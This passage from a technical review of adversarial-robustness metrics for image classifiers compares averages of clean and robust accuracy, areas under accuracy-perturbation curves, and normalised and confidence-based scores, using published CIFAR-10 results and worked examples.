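That network comes from a method called AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* compares it with a new method, ARREST, which starts from an ordinarily trained network and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples while holding its internal representations of clean images near their original values. Both use WideResNet-34-10, and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at 8/255. The paper reports the accuracies and their sums, from which the other two means follow:

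| | AWP, CIFAR-10 | ARREST, CIFAR-10 | AWP, CIFAR-100 | ARREST, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.57 | 90.24 | 60.38 | 73.05 |
| Robust accuracy | 54.04 | 50.20 | 28.86 | 24.32 |
| Sum | 139.61 | **140.44** | 89.24 | **97.37** |
| Geometric mean | **68.0** | 67.3 | 41.7 | **42.1** |
| Harmonic mean | **66.2** | 64.5 | **39.1** | 36.5 |

On CIFAR-10, ARREST has 4.67 points more clean accuracy than AWP and 3.84 points less robust accuracy, a gain of 1.22 clean points for each robust point lost. ARREST has the higher sum because a gain of more than 1 is enough to raise it. Raising the geometric mean takes a gain of between 1.6 and 1.8 over this range, and raising the harmonic mean takes between 2.5 and 3.2, so AWP scores higher on both. On CIFAR-100, ARREST gains 2.79 clean points per robust point lost, which is enough to give it the higher geometric mean but not the higher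 harmonic mean.

The paper reports the sum and its own score, which is the distance from a curve fitted to the results of existing methods and ARREST itself. ARREST ranks first on both datasets by both measures, but it ranks below AWP on both datasets by the harmonic mean, which the paper does not report.

Such reversals are common. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* lists results for 18 published methods on CIFAR-10, nearly all with ResNet-18. Of the 153 pairs, 98 are incomparable, and the mean and the harmonic mean rank 28 of those in opposite orders. DAJAT, at (85.71, 52.48), ranks first by the mean, while RiFT, at (83.44, 53.65), ranks first by the harmonic mean. VFD, at (88.30, 46.60), is fifth by the mean and twelfth by the harmonic mean.

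The score also depends on the attack used to measure R. Gowda and colleagues proposed CURE, a training method that updates only selected weights. In their main table, they compute NRR using the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older optimisation-based attack, and CURE ranks first on WideResNet-34-10 with 67.60, ahead of another method, LAS-AT, with 67.19. In an appendix they use AutoAttack instead, and LAS-AT leads by 65.79 to 65.19, although CURE still has a slightly higher sum. AutoAttack gives the more reliable figure, so CURE does not have the best NRR on this network, but it does on ResNet-18 under both attacks.

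### The weight as an attack rate

Suppose an attacker perturbs a randomly chosen share p of a classifier's inputs. The weighted mean, (1 − p)A + pR, is then the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

On CIFAR-10, ARREST is better than AWP by this measure when

(1 − p) × 4.67 > p × 3.84,

which holds when p is below about 0.55. If an attacker perturbs 100 of every 1,000 images, ARREST labels about 862 correctly and AWP about 824. AWP is better only if attackers perturb more than half of the inputs, which seems unlikely for most systems.

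By the same reasoning, reporting the plain mean amounts to assuming that attackers perturb half of all inputs. For small changes around AWP's operating point, the geometric mean trades accuracy against robustness at the same rate as a weighted mean with p = A/(A + R), about 0.61, and the harmonic mean at the same rate as one with p = A²/(A² + R²), about 0.71. Both would be hard to justify for someone who expects few attacks.

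This interpretation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. An attacker usually wants something from the error, such as getting a forbidden image past a filter, so an error on an attacked input may do more harm than an ordinary one. If it does c times as much harm, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes c × p × 3.84. ARREST is then better only when p is below about 0.11 for c = 10, and below about 0.012 for c = 100. This greater harm can justify a strong preference for robustness even when attacks are rare, but the harmonic mean does not take it into account.

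It also assumes that every attack uses exactly the tested budget and is as effective as the attack in the evaluation. Results from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) show how much the budget can matter. The paper varies the share of clean images in training, and two of its WideResNet-28-10 settings on CIFAR-10 give the following accuracies:

| Budget | Fewer clean images | More clean images | Share of attacked inputs at which the two tie |
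|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.19 | 94.56 | – |
| 2/255 | 82.62 | 82.32 | 0.55 |
| 4/255 | 69.40 | 68.87 | 0.41 |
| 8/255 | 48.27 | 46.63 | 0.18 |

If a quarter of inputs are attacked, the setting with fewer clean images is better when the budget is 8/255, and the other setting is better when it is 2/255. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but in general we need to know both the attack rate and the budget to tell which classifier is better. Real attackers may also use several budgets, and then a single value of R is not enough to calculate the expected accuracy.

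### Does a high harmonic mean show balance?

According to Gowda and colleagues, a high NRR shows that a model has achieved a "well-balanced trade-off", while a lower one suggests that it may favour one accuracy over the other. Wang and Liu repeat the second part of this claim. It can be checked by rewriting the formula:

H = (A + R)/2 − (A − R)²/(2(A + R))

The harmonic mean is the ordinary mean minus a penalty for the gap between the two accuracies. On CIFAR-10, AWP has an ordinary mean of 69.8 and a penalty of 3.6, while ARREST has an ordinary mean of 70.2 and a penalty of 5.7.

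The claim is therefore correct for classifiers with the same sum. Two of the 18 published methods, OAAT at (80.24, 51.06) and SOVR at (81.90, 49.40), have the same mean, 65.65. OAAT has the smaller gap and the higher harmonic mean, 62.4 compared with 61.6 for SOVR.

When the sums differ, a higher harmonic mean may come from a higher average instead of a smaller gap. A classifier at (60, 60) has no gap and a harmonic mean of 60, while one at (95, 50) has a harmonic mean of 65.5. In Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 results, PGD training reaches (82.92, 46.74) and MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified examples, reaches (77.93, 46.70). PGD training has the higher harmonic mean, 59.8 to 58.4, even though its gap is 5 points wider.

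PGD training should score higher than MART here because it dominates MART. Raising clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays the same is an improvement, so any score that respects dominance must reward it, even though it always widens the gap between the two. Such a score therefore cannot also measure balance. A reader who wants to know how balanced a classifier is can look at A − R.

A high harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy guarantees a minimum level of robustness. Since clean accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a classifier with a harmonic mean of 65% must have a robust accuracy of at least 48.1%, whereas an arithmetic mean of 65% guarantees only 30%.

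### Why the choice of average does not fix unmatched settings

Bunzel's objection that a single number hides information applies to all of these averages, and so does the problem of comparing methods at unmatched settings.

Comparing methods at mismatched settings can distort the harmonic mean more than the sum. In the invented example of two methods with four settings each, the sum varied twice as much within a method as between the two. The harmonic mean varies by almost 9 points within each method, from 64.2 to 55.4 for method 1 and from 65.6 to 56.7 for method 2, but differs by only about 1.3 points between them at corresponding settings. If method 1 is reported at (84, 52) and method 2 at (92, 41), method 1 scores 7.5 points higher even though it is the worse method.

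A method's rank can depend on which of its operating points a table reports. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* lists 18 methods and uses ReBAT's result with the stronger training adversary, (78.71, 51.49), which ranks fifteenth by the mean and seventh by the harmonic mean. The original ReBAT paper also reports a result with a milder setting, (81.86, 51.13), which would rank eighth and fifth.

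The comparison of AWP and ARREST has the same weakness. ARREST has a threshold that determines when training replaces an adversarial image with a randomly perturbed one. A higher threshold gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. The ARREST paper tested three thresholds on CIFAR-10 but computed its scores only for the lowest, which most favours clean accuracy. AWP has the better harmonic mean against ARREST at that threshold, but a higher one might have changed the result.

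A single-point score can compare methods fairly if researchers tune every method to maximise that score. In the invented example, the best sums are 136 for method 1 and 139 for method 2, and the best harmonic means are 64.2 and 65.6, so both scores correctly rank method 2 higher. The result then applies to users who weigh accuracy against robustness in the same way as the score. For other users, the methods would need to be tuned again.

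Nurlanov and colleagues tuned the weight on the clean loss to maximise the ART score on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, both for their own method and for their main baseline. For two other baselines, they used the original authors' pretrained networks, whose settings had been chosen for other purposes.

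## Accuracy against perturbation size, and the area under that curve

Every average in the previous section uses robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, and changing the budget can change how classifiers rank. The accuracy–perturbation curve shows one classifier's accuracy at every budget. Several researchers have proposed the area under this curve as a score, but they disagree about where the area should end and how much weight each budget should get.

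### Computing the curve

For a classifier f and a test input xᵢ, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes f mislabel xᵢ, with dᵢ = 0 if f is wrong without any perturbation. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose distance dᵢ exceeds ε:

R(f, ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ > ε]

The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* plots the error, 1 − R. It also defines a "margin curve", which counts an input as an error if a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Every margin curve starts at zero error, so it doesn't show clean accuracy.

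The curve can be computed with a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Running the attack once on each input estimates every dᵢ. Sorting these distances gives the whole curve, which drops by 1/N at each one. *Adversarial Frontiers* runs several such attacks and keeps the smallest distance found for each input.

The other way is to run a fixed-budget attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack, at each budget on a grid and join the resulting points. This takes more computation because every point needs a new attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* used ten budgets per network to draw a curve for AutoAttack. In the ℓ2 norm, AutoAttack made up to 7,566 passes through a network at one budget, whereas a group of minimum-norm attacks limited to 4,000 passes produced an entire curve. On 12 of 13 test networks, that curve was at least as close as AutoAttack's to the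 lowest curve obtained by combining all the paper's attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* combines the two approaches. For each input, it runs a binary search for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds.

If an attack misses perturbations that would have worked, the measured curve is too high. Extending the curve to very large budgets can reveal this. When colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so accuracy must fall to zero for every classifier that uses at least two labels. If the measured curve for such a classifier levels off above zero, the attack is failing. If a classifier gives every image the same label, no perturbation can change its output, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, stays at 10% at every budget.

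### Crossing curves

If one classifier's curve lay above another's at every budget, any budget would give the same ranking. In practice, curves often cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, examined 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences and found that 12 of them reported results at only one budget. They then drew curves for small convolutional networks, using five training methods and six datasets that range from handwritten digits to smartphone motion data. Their results for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, converted from errors to robust accuracies in per cent, are:

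| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40 | **62** | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 32 | **43** | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 8 | **27** | 16 | 9 |

KW minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The two MMR methods push decision boundaries away from the training data, MMR + AT in one norm and MMR-UNIV in several. Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, where it trails MMR-UNIV by only one point. KW is third at 1/255 and first at both larger budgets.

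Risse and colleagues also prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. One class lies on the left of a line and the other on the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the gap and the other's is at the right edge, so both have perfect clean accuracy. At the chosen budgets, an attacker can push only the left-hand points across the first boundary and only the right-hand points across the second. Each curve therefore depends on how far the points of just one class are from the boundary, so the steps of the two curves can be set separately.

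The ranking of stronger networks also changes with the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. When the budget moved away from the RobustBench standard, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two in ℓ∞. The paper found only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross above the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ shifts presumably happen at smaller budgets.

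Some crossings between accuracy curves matter little in practice. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a TRADES network is more accurate than one with ordinary PGD training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). At the standard budget of 8/255, TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% under one of the attacks. The order changes only at budgets several times larger, where changes to an image are easy to see.

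Changing the norm can also create or remove a crossing. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by

- the largest absolute weight, in ℓ1;
- the Euclidean length of w, in ℓ2;
- the sum of the absolute weights, in ℓ∞.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* shows that changing the norm stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve horizontally without changing its shape. How much it does so depends on the classifier's weights. With weights (1, 0), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are equal, while with weights (1, 1) each ℓ∞ distance is about 0.71 times the ℓ2 distance. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

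When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can also change with the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* places points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic boundary. In ℓ2 the error jumps from zero to 100% at a single budget, but in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it rises in steps, because the points lie at different distances from the boundary in those norms. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that a network trained with MMR + AT for ℓ2 attacks was more robust than one trained with MMR-UNIV at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are common in the literature. The area under a curve combines budgets within one norm, so it does not resolve disagreements between norms.

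### The area as a mean distance

The full area under the curve equals the average distance dᵢ, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For one input, the bracket in the formula for R equals 1 from ε = 0 up to dᵢ and 0 afterwards, so its integral is dᵢ. Averaging over the inputs gives

∫₀^∞ R(f, ε) dε = (1/N) Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

If the integral stops at a limit M, the same argument gives the average of min(dᵢ, M), so any distance beyond M counts as M.

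Take five test images with distances of 0, 2, 4, 9 and 15, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first image wrong without an attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. The curve has four steps before it reaches zero:

| Budget (in 1/255) | Accuracy | Width of step | Area of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 9 | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 to 15 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |

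The areas add up to 6.0, which equals the mean distance, (0 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 15)/5. The median distance, another common summary, is 4. Accuracy falls below 50% at that budget, and the median would still be 4 if the last image's distance were 150 instead of 15.

An evaluator who runs a fixed-budget attack measures only some points on this curve. At budgets of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the accuracies are 80%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, gives an area of 5.6. Using the accuracy at the right-hand end of each interval gives 4.0, and using the left-hand end gives 7.2. Because the curve never rises, the true area lies between the right-hand and left-hand figures. The gap between them equals the grid spacing times the total drop in accuracy, so halving the spacing halves the gap.

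A classifier that gives every image the same label has an infinite area under the full curve, because no perturbation can make it misclassify the images that do have that label. Without an upper limit on perturbation size, or some other rule, this useless classifier would rank first.

### Fixed upper limits

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, fix the limit in advance and divide by it. Their Area Under the Accuracy Curve (AUAC) is

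AUAC(f) = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max R(f, ε) dε

AUAC is the average height of the curve between zero and ε_max. It is also the expected accuracy if an attacker perturbs every input with a budget drawn uniformly from that range. If the attacker perturbs only a share p of the inputs, the expected accuracy is (1 − p)A + p × AUAC, the weighted mean from the previous section with AUAC in place of R. In the five-image example, AUAC is 55% when ε_max is 8/255, 37.5% when it is 16/255 and 20% when it is 30/255.

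Bouniot and colleagues use perturbation limits of 16/255 and 30/255. They judge that people can see the perturbation above 16/255 and can no longer recognise the image's class above 30/255. They apply both limits to their own method, Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT), which adds to adversarial training a penalty on the distance between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. σ is a parameter of that distance. Their results for ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 are below. The last column is the average accuracy between the two limits, which can be calculated from the two areas.

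| | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 | Average from 16/255 to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 44.18 | 26.53 | 6.4 |
| SAT, σ = 0.1 | 39.94 | 28.16 | **14.7** |
| SAT, σ = 1 | 44.26 | **29.69** | 13.0 |
| SAT, σ = 10 | **44.69** | 28.09 | 9.1 |

The best σ is 10 when the area is measured up to a perturbation size of 16/255 and 1 when it is measured up to 30/255. Bouniot and colleagues use σ = 1 in their other experiments. At σ = 1, SAT leads ordinary PGD training by 0.08 points with the lower limit and by 3.16 points with the higher one. Almost all of SAT's advantage on this network therefore comes from perturbations that Bouniot and colleagues themselves class as visible to people, so its importance depends on whether anyone will look at the images. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, SAT leads by 2.56 points even with the lower limit.

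A limit based on the distances between images is less subjective. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes in samples of each dataset. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They conclude that any classifier must give up some accuracy or some robustness beyond this distance, but the conflict starts at half the distance, because an attacker can move both images to their midpoint, where the classifier can give only one label. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10, so both of Bouniot and colleagues' limits fall below it. For the traffic signs it is about 9/255, so the same limits would include budgets at which no classifier can be fully accurate.

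The area also depends on where the range starts. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers that learn from each example only once, using seven ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 on four sets of small greyscale images. An area over that range leaves out clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks smaller than 0.05. On Fashion-MNIST, one of the four sets, the smallest distance between classes is 0.36, so the conflict between some pairs of images begins at 0.18, about halfway through the range.

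### Limits that depend on the classifier

Other scores avoid a fixed limit by stopping where the classifier is no longer useful. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, define the Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) as the area between the classifier's curve and the accuracy N of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If S is the budget at which the curve falls to N, then

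ARA(f) = ∫₀^S (R(f, ε) − N) dε ≈ ½S(A − N)

The approximation holds when the curve is close to a straight line, because the area is then a triangle of width S and height A − N. A classifier that gives every image the same label has an ARA of zero, as it should.

Woods and colleagues measure a perturbation by its root-mean-square size, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of input values. This puts images of different sizes on the same scale. They compare a ResNet-44 trained with their own method against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

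| | Their ResNet-44 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy A | 68.4% | 90.9% |
| Budget S at which accuracy falls to 10% | about 0.07 | about 0.03 |
| ½S(A − N) | 0.0204 | 0.0121 |
| Measured ARA | 0.0197 | 0.0124 |

The ResNet-44's ARA is 59% higher than the ResNet-50's, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes on clean images. The curves cross at about 0.013, which is an ℓ2 norm of about 0.72 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the ResNet-50 is still more accurate at RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If both curves are treated as straight lines, the ResNet-44 has about 0.0014 less area than the ResNet-50 before the crossing and about 0.0097 more after it. Woods and colleagues see the lack of an arbitrary bound on the attack as an advantage of ARA, but it also means that a classifier can get most of its score at budgets several times the usual one, with accuracies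 that few users would accept.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, address this problem with a minimum accuracy τ, below which they treat a classifier as useless. They start from a general formula for expected performance:

∫ R(f, ε) · 1[R(f, ε) ≥ τ] · p(ε) dε

Here p(ε) is the probability density of attacks of size ε. If τ = 0 and attackers perturb a share p of the inputs at one fixed budget and leave the rest alone, the formula gives the weighted mean (1 − p)A + pR. When nothing is known about likely attacks, McCoppin and colleagues give every budget equal weight and drop the constant factor. This gives expected viable performance (EVP), the area under the curve up to the first budget at which accuracy falls below τ.

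The threshold should come from the application. If a mail-sorting system costs more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%, then τ is 95%. For other cases, McCoppin and colleagues suggest

τ = 1/C + ½√((1/C)(1 − 1/C))

where C is the number of classes. This gives 25% for 10 classes, 6% for 100 and 1.7% for 1,000. It is a statistical convention for performing noticeably better than chance, so it may be much too low for a real product.

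The ranking of networks can depend on the choice of τ. McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three adversarially trained ones. For τ above about 95%, the ordinary network had the highest EVP. Between 85% and 95%, the network trained against an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 did best, and at lower thresholds, networks trained against larger budgets did best.

A sharp threshold can also make the score jump when τ changes slightly. In the five-image example, EVP is 4.8/255 at τ = 40% and 2.8/255 at τ = 41%, because the curve stays at exactly 40% between budgets of 4/255 and 9/255. Curves from thousands of images rarely have such wide steps, but a nearly flat stretch near τ has a similar effect. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work.

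When τ equals the naive accuracy N, EVP and ARA stop at the same budget, but EVP counts the whole area under the curve while ARA counts only the part above N. In the example with N = 10%, EVP is 6.0/255 and ARA is 4.5/255. The difference is the area of a rectangle of height 10% and width 15/255. Maintaining low accuracy up to a large budget therefore raises EVP more than ARA.

*Adversarial Frontiers* uses a group of classifiers to set the limit. For each test image, it takes the largest distance that any classifier in the group achieves. These distances define a "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary classifier that matches the group's most robust classifier on each image. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area under this frontier, both measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Every curve in the group has also reached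 zero by then, so the index equals the classifier's mean distance divided by the mean of the largest distances, and it ranks classifiers in the same order as their mean distances. Adding a classifier to the group can lower the others' indices but cannot change their order.

### Confidence in place of accuracy

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes adversarial hypervolume, which replaces accuracy with confidence. For each input, F(z) is the smallest margin an attacker can reach with a perturbation of size z. The margin is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other label, or zero if this difference is negative. The score is the integral of F from zero to the budget ε, averaged over the test images. Guo and colleagues use the standard RobustBench budgets for ε. They divide the range into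 ten equal intervals, take the margin at the right-hand end of each and rescale the range to length 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

The margin is positive only when the classifier is right, and it never exceeds 1, so the score cannot exceed AUAC for the same range and attack. A correctly classified input with a margin of 0.1 adds a tenth as much to the score as to AUAC.

Including confidence can reverse the ranking by accuracy. Some of Guo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ are:

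| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | **92.44** | **72.35** | 0.4286 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.68 | 61.77 | 0.4993 |
| Their ResNet-18 | 90.15 | 54.70 | 0.4622 |
| Their ResNet-18 without synthetic training data | 86.60 | 40.84 | **0.5626** |

The WideResNet-28-10 dominates every other network in the table and has the lowest hypervolume. The last network is the worst on both accuracies and has the highest hypervolume. Guo and colleagues attribute this high hypervolume to overconfidence and conclude that evaluators need both robust accuracy and hypervolume.

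Rescaling a network's raw outputs can raise its adversarial hypervolume without changing any prediction. The network converts these outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. Multiplying them all by 2 preserves their order, so every label and the accuracy–perturbation curve stay the same, but the margin increases wherever the classifier is right. With two classes and raw outputs of 2 and 1, for example, the margin rises from 0.46 to 0.76. Adversarial hypervolume may still help to compare networks whose confidence is equally well calibrated, but as a score for robust classification it fails to respect dominance.

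### Equal areas, different uses

Two classifiers can have the same area and suit quite different purposes. Suppose classifier P's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% on clean images to zero at 10/255, and classifier Q's from 60% to zero at 15/255. Both areas are triangles, and both equal 4.5/255:

½ × 0.9 × 10/255 = ½ × 0.6 × 15/255

The curves cross at 6/255, where both classifiers are 36% accurate.

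| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 4/255 | **54%** | 44% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 18% | **28%** |
| Full area, or mean distance | 4.5/255 | 4.5/255 |
| AUAC up to 8/255 | **54%** | 44% |
| AUAC up to 16/255 | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| ARA with N = 10% | **3.6/255** | 3.1/255 |
| EVP with τ = 25% | **4.2/255** | 3.7/255 |
| EVP with τ = 50% | **3.1/255** | 1.4/255 |

P would be better for labelling a photo library, where most images are ordinary and a person might notice a heavily altered one. Q might be better for an automatic filter against forbidden uploads, where nobody looks at the images and attackers therefore don't need to hide their changes.

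Even at 10/255, where Q's advantage is largest, it is only 20 points, while P's advantage on clean images is 30 points. If attackers perturb a share p of the inputs at 10/255, Q labels more inputs correctly only when 0.2p > 0.3(1 − p), which is true when p is above 60%. If an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as an error on a clean one, Q is the better choice when p exceeds about 1.5%.

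The full area contains none of this information. ARA and EVP rank P higher because they discount low accuracies, which Q has over much of its range. An AUAC with a limit below 15/255 also ranks P higher, because it cuts off part of Q's curve. Each rule breaks the tie with an assumption about which attacks or accuracies matter, so a user should check that the assumption suits the intended use.

### One classifier's curve and a method's other settings

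The area under an accuracy–perturbation curve depends on both clean accuracy and robustness, since the curve starts at clean accuracy and robustness affects the rest of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that this makes it unfair to compare areas between models with different clean accuracies, and some scores divide by clean accuracy for that reason. But the curve describes one trained classifier, so it does not show the accuracies that the same method could reach with other trade-off settings.

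Comparisons by area depend on the setting each paper reports. Bouniot and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with two budgets and measured AUAC with an attack that seeks small perturbations. "Mixed" training uses both clean and attacked images in each batch.

| Method and training budget | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 4/255 | **52.56** | 34.93 |
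| PGD training, 8/255 | 52.05 | **36.07** |
| Mixed training, 4/255 | 51.50 | 33.44 |
| Mixed training, 8/255 | 52.22 | 34.89 |

With the lower limit, PGD training beats mixed training if both train at 4/255 but loses to it if both train at 8/255. The better training budget for PGD is 4/255 with the lower limit and 8/255 with the higher one. Bouniot and colleagues suggest using AUAC to choose the training budget. This is possible once the user has set a limit, but it requires training a network and computing a curve for each candidate budget.

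## What areas reward: starting accuracy and easy inputs

The area under an accuracy–perturbation curve can grow for reasons that have little to do with resisting attacks. Higher clean accuracy makes the curve start higher, an effect some researchers try to remove by division. A classifier can also gain area on inputs that were already hard to attack while losing it on the rest. This has led to a dispute over the average certified radius, a common score for classifiers with provable robustness.

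### Dividing by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to know whether networks trained on MNIST are more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the same training recipe, ResNet50 reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST curve would enclose more area even if both fell in the same proportion. They therefore divide by the accuracy at the start of the range. Their normalised area over budgets from ε₀ to ε₁ is

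NA(f) = ∫ R(f, ε) dε / [R(f, ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀)]

The formula comes from averaging the relative change in accuracy over the range:

(1/(ε₁ − ε₀)) ∫ [R(f, ε) − R(f, ε₀)]/R(f, ε₀) dε = NA(f) − 1

This average lies between −1 and 0, and adding 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.

When ε₀ = 0, the starting accuracy is the clean accuracy A. The ratio R(f, ε)/A is then the retained accuracy, the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. NA is the average retained accuracy over the range, or AUAC divided by A. Since the area is also a mean distance, NA equals the mean of min(dᵢ, ε₁)/ε₁ over only the correctly classified inputs.

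Kunhardt and colleagues trained three kinds of network 20 times on each dataset, using the same 20 sets of initial weights for both. They attacked the networks at nine ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by ε in a single step. The mean normalised areas were:

| | MNIST, fully trained | CIFAR-10, fully trained | CIFAR-10, after one epoch |
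|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.156 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.222 |
| Fully connected network | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.087 |

The fully trained MNIST networks score four to nine times as high as the CIFAR-10 ones. Normalising does not create this gap. Multiplying ResNet50's scores by its approximate clean accuracies gives unnormalised areas of about 0.57 on MNIST and 0.11 on CIFAR-10, which are even further apart.

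The paper also reports an experiment that separates the effect of the images from that of the task. Each digit was blended with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and networks were trained to recognise one or the other. ResNet50 scored 0.296 when trained to recognise the digit and 0.084 when trained to recognise the object, so the task matters even when the images are alike. Both scores are below those for the unblended images, so the images matter too.

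These figures are better evidence of how the networks rank than of how robust they are. The largest budget is nearly ten times the one RobustBench uses, and FGSM is a weak attack. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets, which a true accuracy–perturbation curve cannot do. A network that starts at 80% accuracy and guesses at random under any attack would score 0.125, and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 scores only 0.139.

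Not every "normalised" area divides by the model's own starting accuracy. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, test agents that control simulated robots with a learned model of their surroundings. They introduce a "clean-normalized" area because clean performance differs between models, but their formula is

nAUC = AUC / [(ε_K − ε₀) · C_B]

where ε_K is the largest budget and C_B is a constant for the whole benchmark, 1,000 for one set of tasks and 1 for the other. This puts the two sets on one scale but leaves in every difference in clean performance between agents.

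The distinction can change a ranking. Under one of the attacks on the robot-arm tasks, the agent Dreamer-InfoNCE has an nAUC of 0.656 and an average clean success rate of 1.00, while R2-Dreamer has 0.651 and 0.98. Dividing each nAUC by the agent's success rate gives 0.656 for Dreamer-InfoNCE and 0.664 for R2-Dreamer, which puts R2-Dreamer ahead.

### What normalising rewards

A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label never loses any of its 10% accuracy, so its normalised area is a perfect 1. Kunhardt and colleagues warn about a different problem with chance performance. The score misleads when one dataset has two classes and another has ten, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first and 10% on the second.

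The problem is not confined to useless classifiers. Take the earlier five-image example, and suppose that a second classifier differs only in getting the second image wrong from the start:

| | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Distances (in 1/255) | 0, 2, 4, 9, 15 | 0, 0, 4, 9, 15 |
| Clean accuracy | **80%** | 60% |
| AUAC up to 16/255 | **37.5%** | 35.0% |
| Normalised area up to 16/255 | 46.9% | **58.3%** |

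The second classifier is no better than the original at any budget, but it has a higher normalised area because its extra mistake removes a fragile image from the average. Something similar may explain why all three networks in the table above scored higher on CIFAR-10 after one epoch than after full training. By the end of training, they had presumably learned to recognise many more images, some of them only by a small margin.

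The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can also rank a published defence above one that dominates it. In Wang and Liu's results, MART retains 59.9% of its clean accuracy under attack, while PGD training, which dominates MART, retains only 56.4%. When clean accuracy A rises by one point, robust accuracy R must rise by R/A points to keep the ratio constant. A method that correctly classifies more clean images therefore scores lower unless it also classifies enough of those additional images correctly under attack.

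### Attacking only correctly classified inputs

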